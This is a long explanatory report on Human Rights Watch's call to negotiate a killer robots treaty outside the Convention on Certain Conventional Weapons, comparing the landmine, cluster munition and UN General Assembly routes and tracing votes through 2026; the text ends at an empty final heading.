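# Human Rights Watch's call to negotiate a killer robots treaty outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

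## Why Human Rights Watch concluded that the CCW could not produce a treaty

In November 2022, Human Rights Watch called on governments to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons systems in a new forum. Diplomats had discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapons. The CCW's members decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a decision. Human Rights Watch had come to think that the members would not agree even to start negotiating.

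An autonomous weapons system, which campaigners call a "killer robot", is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets based on sensor data without further human approval. Human Rights Watch works on the subject through its Arms Division and co-founded the coalition Stop Killer Robots ("the campaign"). According to Human Rights Watch (2022), the campaign had more than 190 member organisations in 67 countries.

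*Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2021), a briefing paper by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC), sets out the treaty they want. It would require states to keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), the press release for the paper, explains that this means people can understand and predict the technology and that it operates within limits of space and time. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that by their nature lack such control, such as complex machine-learning systems with unpredictable effects, and those that target people. All other autonomous weapons would stay lawful, under rules that keep them under human control. These could include a system that fires only at incoming missiles.

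The two organisations doubt that a machine could reliably tell a fighter from a civilian or recognise a soldier trying to surrender, since both judgements can depend on tone of voice, body language and local custom. They also expect a gap in accountability, because a court would struggle to convict a commander who could not foresee what the weapon would do. The existing laws of war mostly govern how armies use weapons, so the organisations want the treaty to cover development and production too, which they hope would prevent an arms race.

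### How the CCW takes decisions

The CCW is a framework treaty. Its main text contains general provisions, and its bans and restrictions are in protocols, each a binding agreement on one kind of weapon. According to the UN disarmament office's page *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, there are five protocols, and members can negotiate more. The five cover undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A state that joins the CCW must accept at least two of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance*.

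CCW members agreed in 2013 to take up autonomous weapons, and experts met informally in each of the next three years, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts. In December 2016 the Fifth Review Conference created the Group of Governmental Experts (the "expert group"), which is open to every member. A Review Conference meets about every five years and can set new work. Between Review Conferences, members meet annually to settle the expert group's mandate, the agreed text that sets its tasks and deadlines.

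Two UN disarmament officials, Ebo and Prizeman (2026), explain in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* that consensus exists when no state formally objects, even if some have serious reservations. Rule 34 in the CCW Review Conference's *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) does not use the word "consensus" and refers to Article 8 of the convention for how to take decisions, but the expert group's mandates require the group to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus".

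Human Rights Watch and IHRC described three steps to a new protocol. The expert group would recommend a mandate to negotiate, the Review Conference would adopt a mandate with or without that recommendation, and members would then negotiate and adopt the protocol. A single objection could end the effort at any step.

### From a warning to a call

Human Rights Watch raised the possibility of negotiations outside the CCW well before it recommended them. In June 2019, its arms advocacy director, Wareham, spoke for the campaign about a draft plan to spend two more years working "towards developing a framework". In her *Statement to the CCW Consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, she told delegates that if they only talked for that long, it would be "impossible to contain this issue to the CCW" and states that wanted a treaty would find another path.

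*Crunch Time*, published on 1 December 2021, called for CCW members to commit to starting negotiations elsewhere as soon as possible, but only if they failed to adopt a negotiating mandate at the Sixth Review Conference later that month. The conference, held from 13 to 17 December, did not adopt one. Days later, Human Rights Watch (2021) wrote that a stand-alone process or one under the UN General Assembly "could be a promising alternative".

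Two more sessions of the expert group followed in 2022, and on 10 November the condition disappeared. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), again written with the Harvard clinic, calls on states to pursue an alternative process to negotiate a legally binding instrument "as soon as possible". The process should have four features:

- a common purpose of creating new law, to which every negotiating state is committed;
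- majority voting on all decisions, procedural and substantive;
- a clear and ambitious deadline for negotiating and adopting the treaty;
- wide participation by states, UN agencies, international institutions and non-governmental organisations.

The recommendation leaves open whether willing states convene talks outside the UN, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions, or the General Assembly convenes them, as it did for the nuclear weapons ban. Human Rights Watch argued that work on a treaty elsewhere would not prevent further work in the CCW.

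### The four faults

Each recommended feature addresses a fault that Human Rights Watch found in the CCW, beginning with the lack of a common purpose. By 2022 members disagreed about whether to have a treaty at all. In March, ten states proposed a roadmap to a new protocol. A group of six led by the United States offered principles and good practices instead, and the United Kingdom proposed a document on how existing law applies. Russia wanted no new rules. In July it spoke of the weapons' "advantages" and argued that, unlike people, they cannot panic. Cuba replied that panic might sometimes be a good thing. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' official record, *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), lists the options, from binding instruments to "no further legal measures".

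Human Rights Watch describes treaty supporters as the "vast majority" of members, but the count is less clear than that phrase suggests. According to a campaign statement in March 2022, 70 of the 126 CCW parties wanted to negotiate a binding instrument. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than 100 states, also called for a treaty, but India, a member, opposed one.

Human Rights Watch considers the consensus rule the main obstacle to a treaty. In December 2021, the expert group failed to agree on any recommendations to the Review Conference. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, attributes much of that failure to Russia and a handful of other states, particularly India and Cuba, that opposed most of the draft. The Review Conference then told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" over ten days in 2022. This mandate did not rule out a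 new protocol, and it mentioned existing protocols as examples, but it did not authorise negotiations. According to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*, Russia and the United States were the main states to use the consensus rule against binding limits. Sixteen states, including Germany, Brazil and South Africa, complained in a joint statement that members should not abuse the consensus practice. The Review Conference also failed to agree to hold informal consultations on incendiary weapons, because Russia and Cuba objected.

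The clearest example came in March 2022, when Russia, which had just invaded Ukraine, refused to adopt the agenda because it said sanctions made it harder for its experts to reach Geneva. Switzerland replied that it had no travel restrictions that would keep Russian officials out. The dispute took up two of the meeting's five days. Acheson (2022) reported in *We will not weaponise our way out of horror* that Russia then allowed only informal discussion, without a webcast. The group did not adopt an agenda until 25 July.

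In the July session, the chair's draft report described possible elements of an agreement and the kinds of human control that weapons require. A few states would not accept these passages, and *Road to nowhere* (Acheson, 2022) describes how all of the passages disappeared from the final text. Acheson belongs to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, a member of the campaign, and Human Rights Watch relies heavily on that organisation's bulletins for its account of the meetings. The official report confirms that there were three days of informal meetings in March and that the conclusions run to four short paragraphs. It gives no reason for the informal format. According to *Denial cannot stop the reality of momentum* (Acheson, 2022), the United States suggested adding a reason, and Russia objected to that too.

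The complaint about deadlines is less well supported. Human Rights Watch points out that the group ended 2022 by recommending nearly the same mandate for 2023, adding only that it should "intensify" its consideration of proposals. It also cites a dispute over meeting time. Germany, supported by at least 14 states including the United States and the United Kingdom, proposed 20 days for 2023, Russia insisted on 10, and the session closed without a decision. The dispute was about how long to meet each year, not when to finish. Human Rights Watch called 10 days a decrease, but the group had met for only 10 days in 2022, so Russia was asking for no change.

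The last fault, which Human Rights Watch calls threats to inclusivity, affects both states and non-governmental organisations. Large military powers can block a decision without much fear, but a small state that does so risks alienating an ally it needs. Non-governmental organisations can face objections when they speak. On 28 July 2022, Russia and India interrupted a speaker from one such organisation during the discussion of the draft report. Russia argued that rule 49 gave observers no right to propose changes to a text. In the 2006 draft, that rule lets non-governmental organisations attend public meetings, and speak in plenary if the presiding officer invites them and the meeting approves. It does not mention drafting suggestions. The chair let the speaker continue. Russia tried again the next evening, after the meeting had moved to a room without interpreters, and failed again.

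Those attempts failed, but later ones went further. In November 2023, members kept civil society out of their discussion of a new mandate, according to Reaching Critical Will, the league's disarmament programme. A year later, members held the whole annual meeting informally because Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if they restricted observers, Varella (2024) reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*.

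### What a vote would have changed

The consensus rule alone caused much of the trouble in 2022. Most delegations wanted to adopt the agenda in March, meet for 20 days the next year and hear from campaigners. The United States and the United Kingdom opposed a treaty, but they sided with its supporters against Russia on each of these points, so a vote would have settled them quickly.

A majority could have set a deadline in 2021 if members had been free to vote. But members did agree on a target in November 2023, when they encouraged the expert group to finish before the end of 2025 and report to the Seventh Review Conference. The group missed that date but adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair said in a United Nations transcript. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that two months later the Review Conference gave no mandate for a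 treaty because Russia blocked negotiations. The target may have helped the experts finish their report, but it gave Russia no reason to accept what most states wanted to do next.

The CCW can adopt a ban by consensus. In 1995 its members adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, and in 2003 they agreed on another about explosive remnants of war. No state maintained its objections to the end in either case. But several members with large armed forces, including Russia, India, Israel and the United States, are investing heavily in autonomous weapons and have said that existing law is enough. The consensus rule allows these states to block a treaty, but it is not the reason they oppose one.

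A CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it, so Russia or the United States could have protected itself by letting others negotiate one and then declining to join. By vetoing a negotiating mandate, they kept willing states from using the CCW to bind themselves. One likely motive was to prevent a treaty from stigmatising these weapons even for countries outside it, which is the effect Human Rights Watch hopes for.

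It is harder to predict how a vote on the treaty itself would have gone. Human Rights Watch's models required a two-thirds majority on matters of substance, so 70 states could carry a vote only if no more than 105 took part. Seventy-three members, on both sides of the argument, attended the expert group in 2022. There may also be more opponents than the record shows. Ebo and Prizeman observe that consensus in another disarmament body, the Conference on Disarmament, lets states "hide behind" the one delegation that objects.

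No voting rule would give the states a common goal. Human Rights Watch therefore proposes that the states that do share one negotiate the treaty, while the others could "disengage and, if they choose, come on board at a later date". This would produce a text, but it would not resolve the disagreement, and supporters would face it again when they asked Russia, India and the United States to sign.

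## The independent route: the landmine and cluster munition treaties as models

Governments have twice negotiated a weapons ban elsewhere after failing to get one through the CCW. Willing states negotiated both the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 and the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 in talks they convened outside the UN. Human Rights Watch worked on both treaties and largely bases its case for a separate killer robots treaty on them.

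### The Ottawa Process

By the mid-1990s, antipersonnel landmines had killed and maimed many civilians in Afghanistan, Angola and Cambodia. The UN Secretary-General and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted a total ban, as did the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition that Human Rights Watch helped launch in 1992. But the CCW's First Review Conference, in 1995 and 1996, only tightened the existing protocol on mines. The new version set different rules for "smart" mines, which disable themselves after a time, and "dumb" ones, which do not, but still allowed armies to use both under certain conditions.

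In October 1996, Canada held a conference in Ottawa for governments that wanted to go further. To take part, a state had to endorse a draft declaration calling for urgent negotiations on a ban. Human Rights Watch puts the number of states at 75. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) gives 50, plus 24 observers, and the observers probably explain most of the difference. At the end of the conference, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged everyone to return in 14 months, at the end of 1997, to sign a finished treaty.

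Canada ran the process with a core group of ten other states: Austria, Belgium, Germany, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland. Governments discussed the draft treaty in Vienna, Bonn, Johannesburg and Brussels between February and June 1997. Another declaration, issued at the Brussels meeting, committed its signatories to negotiate a treaty by the end of the year. Only states that signed it could take full part in the final negotiations, held in Oslo from 1 to 18 September. Other governments could attend as observers, alongside UN agencies, the ICRC and the landmine campaign.

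Under the rules in Oslo, a change to the substance of the draft needed a two-thirds majority. The organisers modelled this on the conference that wrote the 1977 additional protocols to the Geneva Conventions. Nobody called a vote, but the rule still mattered, especially for the United States. The US delegation wanted an exception for one geographic area, looser definitions, and reservations that would have delayed the treaty's entry into force. It needed the support of two-thirds of the delegations to get these changes, whereas in the CCW it could have withheld its consent until it got them. It left Oslo without the changes and did not sign the treaty.

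The conference adopted the treaty on 18 September, and 121 states signed it in Ottawa that December (122 by Global Rift's count). It bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines. Members must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten.

These arrangements addressed the faults that Human Rights Watch found in the CCW. The two declarations settled that there would be a ban before states negotiated its terms, the voting rule removed the veto, and Axworthy's challenge set a deadline. Campaigners could attend sessions of the CCW's main conference on mines only as members of a government's delegation. In Oslo, they took part in their own right and won provisions on help for victims, though one US negotiator complained that the talks were "a free for all".

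The entry condition was probably the least effective of these measures. It did not keep out the United States, which came to Oslo and tried to weaken the treaty. The voting rule limited what the US delegation could do there.

### The Oslo Process

Cluster munitions scatter many bomblets over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill people years later. Israel used them heavily in Lebanon in the summer of 2006. At the CCW's Third Review Conference that November, several states blocked a proposal to negotiate a protocol on them. On the last day, Norway announced that it would start its own process.

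Norway followed the Canadian model closely. In February 2007, 46 states endorsed a declaration in Oslo that set the end of 2008 as the deadline for a cluster munitions treaty. Meetings in Lima, Vienna and Wellington followed. States had to endorse a second declaration, agreed in Wellington, to participate fully in the final negotiations in Dublin, where 107 states adopted the convention by acclamation on 30 May 2008. The two-thirds rule applied, as it had in the landmine negotiations, but was not used in either case.

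Signatories of the Wellington Declaration agreed to negotiate a treaty from a specific draft, which the core group had written and revised after each conference. The core group avoided the UN practice of putting disputed wording in square brackets, which keeps even the weakest option in the text until the end. The CCW still does this. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that by the fourth day of the November 2026 Review Conference, brackets surrounded every operative part of a proposal to negotiate on autonomous weapons.

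Norway also paid for delegates from poorer countries to attend, with help from the UN Development Programme. Dozens of survivors took part as "ban advocates". According to Human Rights Watch, civil society had almost the same status as states but could not formally propose treaty language or adopt the final text.

### The absent powers

China, Russia and the United States have joined neither treaty. Some governments therefore prefer to negotiate on autonomous weapons in the CCW, where every major military power takes part. Human Rights Watch replies that a separate process would be open to all states, and that two-thirds of the countries that had used or produced cluster munitions took part in the Oslo Process. It mainly argues that a strong treaty stigmatises a weapon, and that the stigma affects even countries that never join.

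For about two decades, there was good evidence that the Mine Ban Treaty influenced even states that had not joined it. The political scientists Rosert and Sauer (2020) criticise much of the killer robots campaign's strategy in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, but they credit the treaty with almost completely halting the use, production and trade of antipersonnel mines. They cite Adam Bower's finding that the treaty's "social power" led even outsiders to comply.

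The recent record is worse. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press story on the landmine campaign's annual report, lists Russia, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran as governments outside the treaty that have newly used antipersonnel mines. In November 2024, the United States decided to send such mines to Ukraine, a treaty member. The annual report recorded 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020. But this count is a poor measure of stigma because it includes casualties from mines and other explosives left by earlier fighting. Syria had 1,602 casualties, which one of the report's authors linked to people returning home after the war.

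About 35 countries remain outside the landmine treaty, and most of them have no recorded new use of mines by their armed forces. But many are not at war and have little reason to use mines. The stigma seems to restrain countries that do not badly want the weapon, and to have much less effect on a government like Russia's in the middle of a large war.

The treaty has also lost members. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. All five cited the threat from Russia. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* describes these as the most withdrawals from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Lithuania had already become the first country to leave the cluster munitions convention, in March 2025.

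The withdrawals were lawful. A state can leave the Mine Ban Treaty after six months' notice unless it is in an armed conflict when that period ends. Ukraine therefore cannot leave during the war and has instead declared the treaty "suspended". Landmine Monitor (2025) calls the suspension unlawful, and the 2026 report found that Ukraine had also used mines.

Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025) acknowledges that the landmine ban, though it saves lives, faces serious threats from withdrawals and new use. A speaker at the launch of the 2025 report called the withdrawals "a retreat from the norms" of the treaty (UN Geneva, *UNIDIR Press conference*, 2025).

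Whether rival states join a treaty matters more for autonomous weapons than for mines. Campaigners against landmines could cite studies showing that mines rarely affected the outcome of a conflict. Supporters of autonomous weapons claim these weapons offer a large advantage because they can react at machine speed without waiting for a human command. If that is right, a country that gives them up will worry most when its enemy has not. Poland and Finland gave up mines but later reversed that decision because of their neighbour Russia, which had never joined the mine treaty.

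The CCW's protocol on mines is weaker than the landmine treaty, but China, India, Russia and the United States all accepted it, so some international limits on mines apply to them. Russia's conduct in Ukraine suggests that those limits have not restrained it much. Human Rights Watch prefers a strong treaty, even if the major powers do not join. The landmine record supports that choice, but less strongly than it did in 2022.

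### Legitimacy and security

Some states fear that a treaty made outside the UN would carry less authority. Human Rights Watch answers that the UN helps to run both earlier treaties. The Secretary-General keeps the official texts, receives members' reports and convenes their meetings. Human Rights Watch also notes that in 2022 the Mine Ban Treaty had 164 members and the cluster munitions convention 110, compared with 126 for the CCW and between 96 and 119 for each of its protocols.

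Membership figures still support the comparison. According to the Associated Press story, the Mine Ban Treaty binds 162 countries, since new members, most recently Lebanon, have partly made up for the five that left. The cluster munitions convention had 111 members after Lithuania's exit. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) puts CCW membership at 128. The landmine treaty is therefore more widely accepted than the CCW, and the cluster munitions convention is about as widely accepted as a typical CCW protocol. There is little reason to think that governments reject a treaty because of where it was negotiated.

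The CCW has a reputation for weighing military needs against humanitarian ones, and some states worry that a separate process would neglect security. Human Rights Watch replies that treaty supporters already take security seriously. These supporters warn of an arms race, of weapons reaching armed groups and of a lower threshold for war. At a CCW meeting in 2015, Sri Lanka said that autonomous weapons could speed up warfare and destabilise whole regions. Human Rights Watch argues that only a binding treaty could deal with these risks.

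That reply is about the danger of many countries having the weapons. A defence ministry may worry more about giving them up alone, and the five countries that left the Mine Ban Treaty had a similar concern. Human Rights Watch could have made the stronger point that members of its proposed treaty would give up less than they did with landmines, because some autonomous weapons would remain lawful, while the landmine ban covers the whole category.

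The entry condition may make the problem worse. It keeps doubtful states from weakening the text, but it also excludes the people most likely to explain what would make those states leave later. Letting such states join late, as Human Rights Watch suggests, does not solve this. Finland, for example, joined the Mine Ban Treaty in 2012 and left 14 years later.

### Banning a function

Inspectors can recognise and count landmines, but autonomy, as Rosert and Sauer point out, is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. It comes in degrees, and a system may use it for some tasks and not others. A drone that chooses its own targets may look exactly like one that a person controls. Rosert and Sauer think this makes autonomous weapons hard to stigmatise, because campaigners cannot draw a clear line between the bad weapons and the rest.

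Negotiators in the Oslo Process on cluster munitions also struggled over what to ban, since some governments wanted to keep newer models. The treaty's definition excludes weapons with fewer than ten bomblets if each bomblet exceeds a minimum weight, aims at a single target, and can both destroy and deactivate itself. States can therefore agree on a complicated definition. But human approval of a particular strike is harder to check than the number and weight of bomblets, because it depends on software settings and on what happened at the time, and an inspector can't establish it just by examining the weapon.

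The same difficulty affects compliance. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and others can compare that figure with what each country declared. A duty to keep weapons under human control would produce no such figure. Governments would have to show how they test weapons, train operators and record decisions, and many would regard those details as secret.

The landmine campaign's other strength was its evidence of harm. The ICRC and human rights groups collected data from field hospitals, and photographs of people who had lost limbs made the harm concrete to the public. When the killer robots campaign began in 2013, it had no comparable victims. The term "killer robot" attracted attention, but Rosert and Sauer argue that it also made the problem sound like science fiction.

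States banned blinding lasers in a 1995 CCW protocol, before the weapons had caused widespread harm and after the ICRC had spent years gathering medical and legal experts to persuade governments. However, everyone could imagine being blinded, and the injury would have been easy to recognise. Autonomous weapons leave no characteristic wound, because they can fire the same munitions as other weapons. According to Løvold, the campaign's director was saying by November 2026 that armies were already using the technology on the battlefield. Even so, an investigator at the site of a strike would often struggle to prove that no human chose the target.

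Rosert and Sauer recommended three changes to the campaign's strategy. They argued that it should rely less on the claim that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians, since better technology might weaken that claim. It should instead put more weight on the argument that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity. They also said the campaign should ask for a positive duty to keep human control, which does not require a list of banned weapons. Finally, they wanted it to stay in the CCW and press for majority voting, because the convention does not strictly require consensus. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer also argued that a binding duty of human control was difficult but feasible.

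Human Rights Watch's proposal already includes much of the second recommendation. The third looks less practical, because states that value their veto could use it to block majority voting. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'* takes the opposite view on timing, noting that the landmine and cluster munition campaigns each left the CCW after a single failed Review Conference, while the killer robots campaign stayed for two full cycles, partly because the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted diplomacy.

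### Which ingredients exist

Rosert and Sauer thought in 2020 that it was too early to leave the CCW. Research on how international norms spread suggested that about a third of all states, including some influential ones, had to support a new rule before others would follow. Rosert and Sauer counted 30 states in favour of a ban and no government willing to lead. Norway and Canada, which had led the earlier treaty efforts, had stayed fairly quiet.

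Support has since grown a great deal. Midway through the November 2026 Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported support from about half of the world's states, more than twice the 46 that launched the Oslo Process. But the comparison overstates the campaign's strength, because the 46 had committed to finishing a treaty by a set date, while the 98 favoured a binding instrument in principle and some of them still preferred to negotiate it in the CCW.

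Regional meetings helped build this support, much as they had for landmines. Costa Rica hosted the first in February 2023. More than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states endorsed its final text, the Belén Communiqué, and agreed to work together toward urgent negotiations on a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. Luxembourg and the Philippines held conferences later that year, and the Caribbean Community issued its own declaration in September. West African states called for a treaty in Freetown in April 2024.

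Later that month, Austria brought together representatives of more than 140 countries in Vienna. As chair, Austria wrote a closing summary that affirmed a strong commitment to work urgently for a legal instrument, but delegations did not negotiate the text. The Belén Communiqué is firmer because governments endorsed it, but it sets neither a deadline for a treaty nor a forum for negotiating it. By contrast, the Brussels and Oslo declarations committed their signatories to finish by the end of a specific year.

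Seven states could also form a core group. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reported that in October 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a protocol. All but Brazil and Panama had belonged to the core group for the landmine treaty or the one for the cluster munition treaty. But the seven proposed talks inside the CCW, and gave no sign that they would convene their own if the proposal failed.

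No government appears to have offered to host negotiations on a killer robots treaty. Norway announced the cluster munition talks on the last day of a failed Review Conference in 2006. When the 2026 conference ended in the early hours of 21 November, Løvold wrote that states serious about new rules would have to pursue them elsewhere, but named no country that had agreed to lead.

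## The General Assembly route: how it works and how far it has gone

The UN General Assembly can also convene treaty talks, so supporters of a killer robots treaty would not need one government to host and lead them, as Canada and Norway did for the earlier bans. They would need sponsors for a resolution and enough votes to pass it. Each of the 193 UN members has one vote, and none has a veto. Most Assembly resolutions only make recommendations to governments, but members can also use one to call a conference to negotiate a treaty. They did this for the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which Human Rights Watch takes as its model for this route.

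### The nuclear weapons ban

The nuclear ban also grew out of frustration with a forum that works by consensus. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty commits its members to pursue disarmament, and they meet every five years to review progress. By 2010, many states without nuclear weapons had lost patience because the nuclear powers were modernising their arsenals instead. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted three conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions do to people and the environment, where victims testified alongside experts. After the last one, in Vienna, 127 states signed a pledge to work towards prohibiting and eliminating the weapons.

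The 2015 review conference ended without a final declaration, and supporters of a ban turned to the Assembly, where 138 members voted to create an open-ended working group, which any UN member could join, to develop laws for a world without nuclear weapons. The group recommended a treaty. In 2016, according to Human Rights Watch, 123 states voted for a resolution that convened a UN conference "to negotiate a legally binding instrument to prohibit nuclear weapons". Delegates met for a week in March 2017 and three more weeks in June and July, and completed a treaty about seven months after the resolution.

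As in the landmine talks, the conference could adopt the text by a two-thirds majority. On the last day, 122 states voted for the treaty, the Netherlands voted against it, and one state abstained. Under a consensus rule, the Dutch objection would have blocked the treaty.

The nuclear-armed states chose to stay away, which Human Rights Watch counts as an advantage because nobody was there to resist a strong text. They could have taken full part without first endorsing a declaration, which the landmine and cluster munition talks had required, and only the wording of the resolution committed the conference to a ban. If Russia and the United States chose to attend a conference on autonomous weapons, supporters would have to rely on the two-thirds rule to protect the text. They might well have enough votes, since the 98 states that the campaign counted as supporters of a binding instrument in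 November 2026 would form a two-thirds majority against up to 49 opponents.

Voting to negotiate a treaty is also easier than joining one. By October 2022, the nuclear ban treaty had 68 members, little more than half the number of states that had voted for the conference to negotiate it. None of the members had nuclear weapons.

### What the Assembly offers

More countries can take part in the Assembly than in the CCW. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that at least two dozen of the states attending the Assembly's first meeting on autonomous weapons, in May 2025, had never joined the CCW. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, told the meeting that every UN member should help shape the rules because "the risks are global and so must be the response".

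Human Rights Watch also argues that the CCW has concentrated on military, legal and technical questions under the laws of war, while the General Assembly can give more attention to human rights, ethics and security. This broader scope matters most for autonomous weapons used outside war, such as those a police force could buy, because the laws of war do not govern ordinary policing.

Human Rights Watch admits one serious drawback to the Assembly route. During the nuclear talks, campaigners could speak in the open sessions and hold side events, but neither they nor the ICRC could enter the closed meetings where delegates finished the text. Human Rights Watch calls this "a serious omission" and warns that any Assembly process modeled on those talks would repeat it. Campaigners had a much better position in the cluster munition talks. The CCW is not clearly more open than the Assembly, though,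 since its members kept civil society out of their mandate discussions in 2023.

### Four resolutions

The General Assembly took up autonomous weapons through its First Committee, which deals with disarmament. All UN members sit on the committee, and it votes on each draft resolution before the full Assembly does. In 2022, 70 states made a joint statement on autonomous weapons in the committee. Stop Killer Robots describes the first resolution on the subject, in 2023, as building on that statement.

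Austria introduced that resolution. The committee approved it on 1 November 2023, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). The text asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of governments, international organisations and civil society, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. This was less than the Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC had sought a month earlier, when they urged states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. The Italian Peace and Disarmament Network, a member of the campaign, acknowledged in a statement carried by Atlas of Wars that the resolution did not call for negotiations. Russia still opposed it and planned to vote separately against four of its paragraphs, according to the UN General Assembly's record of the committee meeting.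 Five states in all voted against the draft, according to WILPF UK's *Excellent News! First UN resolution on Autonomous Weapons Systems has Passed*.

The Assembly went a little further in its second resolution, 79/62 of December 2024, which called for informal talks in New York in 2025 (Klare, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*). According to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), these would be the first talks on the subject to include all states. Although the states had voted only for a discussion, Human Rights Watch (2024) said the record vote showed an urgent need to open treaty negotiations.

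Ninety-six countries attended the talks on 12 and 13 May 2025. Many called for a treaty, and most of those wanted a strict ban on unpredictable systems. Algeria argued that removing human judgement from decisions to kill undermines the right to life. Austria, Costa Rica and others worried that nobody would be legally responsible for what the weapons did. The talks were the closest the Assembly has come to the nuclear working group, but they were only an exchange of views, whereas the working group had a mandate to develop legal measures and recommended a treaty.

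The Assembly did not repeat them. Its third resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2025), only "encourages States to conduct further exchanges", without saying where or when. Since 2024, a CCW expert group had been working under a mandate to develop "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Human Rights Watch, 2024), meaning passages that could go into a treaty or a non-binding document. The Assembly's main request was that CCW members work towards completing these elements "with a view to future negotiations". It also put the subject on its own agenda for 2026.

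Stop Killer Robots found this "extremely disappointing". In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), the campaign complained that the text did not reflect most countries' wish to start negotiating, and regretted the loss of the New York talks. Two months before the committee voted, 42 states had told the expert group that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft.

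The fourth text finally called for negotiations, but again in the CCW. On 29 October 2026, the First Committee voted to ask the convention's members to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on these weapons (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

The votes below are in the order for, against and abstaining.

| Year | Main request | First Committee | Full Assembly |
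|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The Secretary-General should collect views | 164–5–8 (WILPF UK) | 152 for (*166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*) |
| 2024 | Informal talks in New York in 2025 | 161–3–13 (Klare) | 166–3–15 (Human Rights Watch) |
| 2025 | CCW members should work towards completing the elements | 156–5–8 (Stop Killer Robots) | 164–6–7 (UN General Assembly) |
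| 2026 | The CCW should advance to negotiations | 163–5–9 (Løvold) | Not known |

Small changes in these totals mean little, because the totals depend partly on which delegations are present. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* attributes the five extra votes in December 2024 to Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada, which had not voted yes in the committee.

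The full Assembly usually takes up the committee's texts in December. In 2026 it had begun by 4 December, when CGTN's *중국 제출 결의안, 유엔총회서 또다시 압도적 찬성 통과* (2026) reported that the Assembly had adopted a Chinese resolution on the peaceful use of technology. It is not clear whether the Assembly had also voted on autonomous weapons by then.

### The change in the American vote

In December 2024, only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the resolution. Fifteen states abstained, including China, India and Israel, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. The United States is not on the Centre's list of abstentions, so it either voted in favour or did not vote. In October 2026, the United States voted against, together with Belarus, Israel, North Korea and Russia.

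The change probably came in 2025. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reported that the United States opposed two resolutions on 6 November that year, one on military AI in general and the other on the use of AI in the command of nuclear weapons. The First Committee approved the third resolution on autonomous weapons the same day, and the United States was probably among the five states that opposed it.

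Løvold writes that the United States prefers open-ended discussions to negotiations, and voluntary guidelines to a protocol. That explains why it opposed the 2026 text, but not why it changed its vote, because it already favoured non-binding principles in 2022. If it had already voted against the milder 2025 text, a change in US policy explains the new vote better than the stronger wording of the 2026 text does. A new administration had taken office in January 2025.

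### One vote under two rules

In October 2026, 163 states voted for the proposal. Under the CCW's consensus practice, either Russia or the United States could have blocked it alone, despite that support.

In October, 163 states voted for the text, 5 voted against and 9 abstained. Under a two-thirds rule of the kind used for the nuclear ban, which counts only votes for and against, the text would have needed 112 votes to pass. With 163 states in favour, opponents would have needed 82 votes to defeat it.

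The comparison shows the effect of the rule on one set of votes, but it does not predict how a vote on a treaty would go. States were voting on a request to the CCW, and many might vote differently on a ban with specific terms or on a proposal to write one outside the CCW.

### What the 163 states voted for

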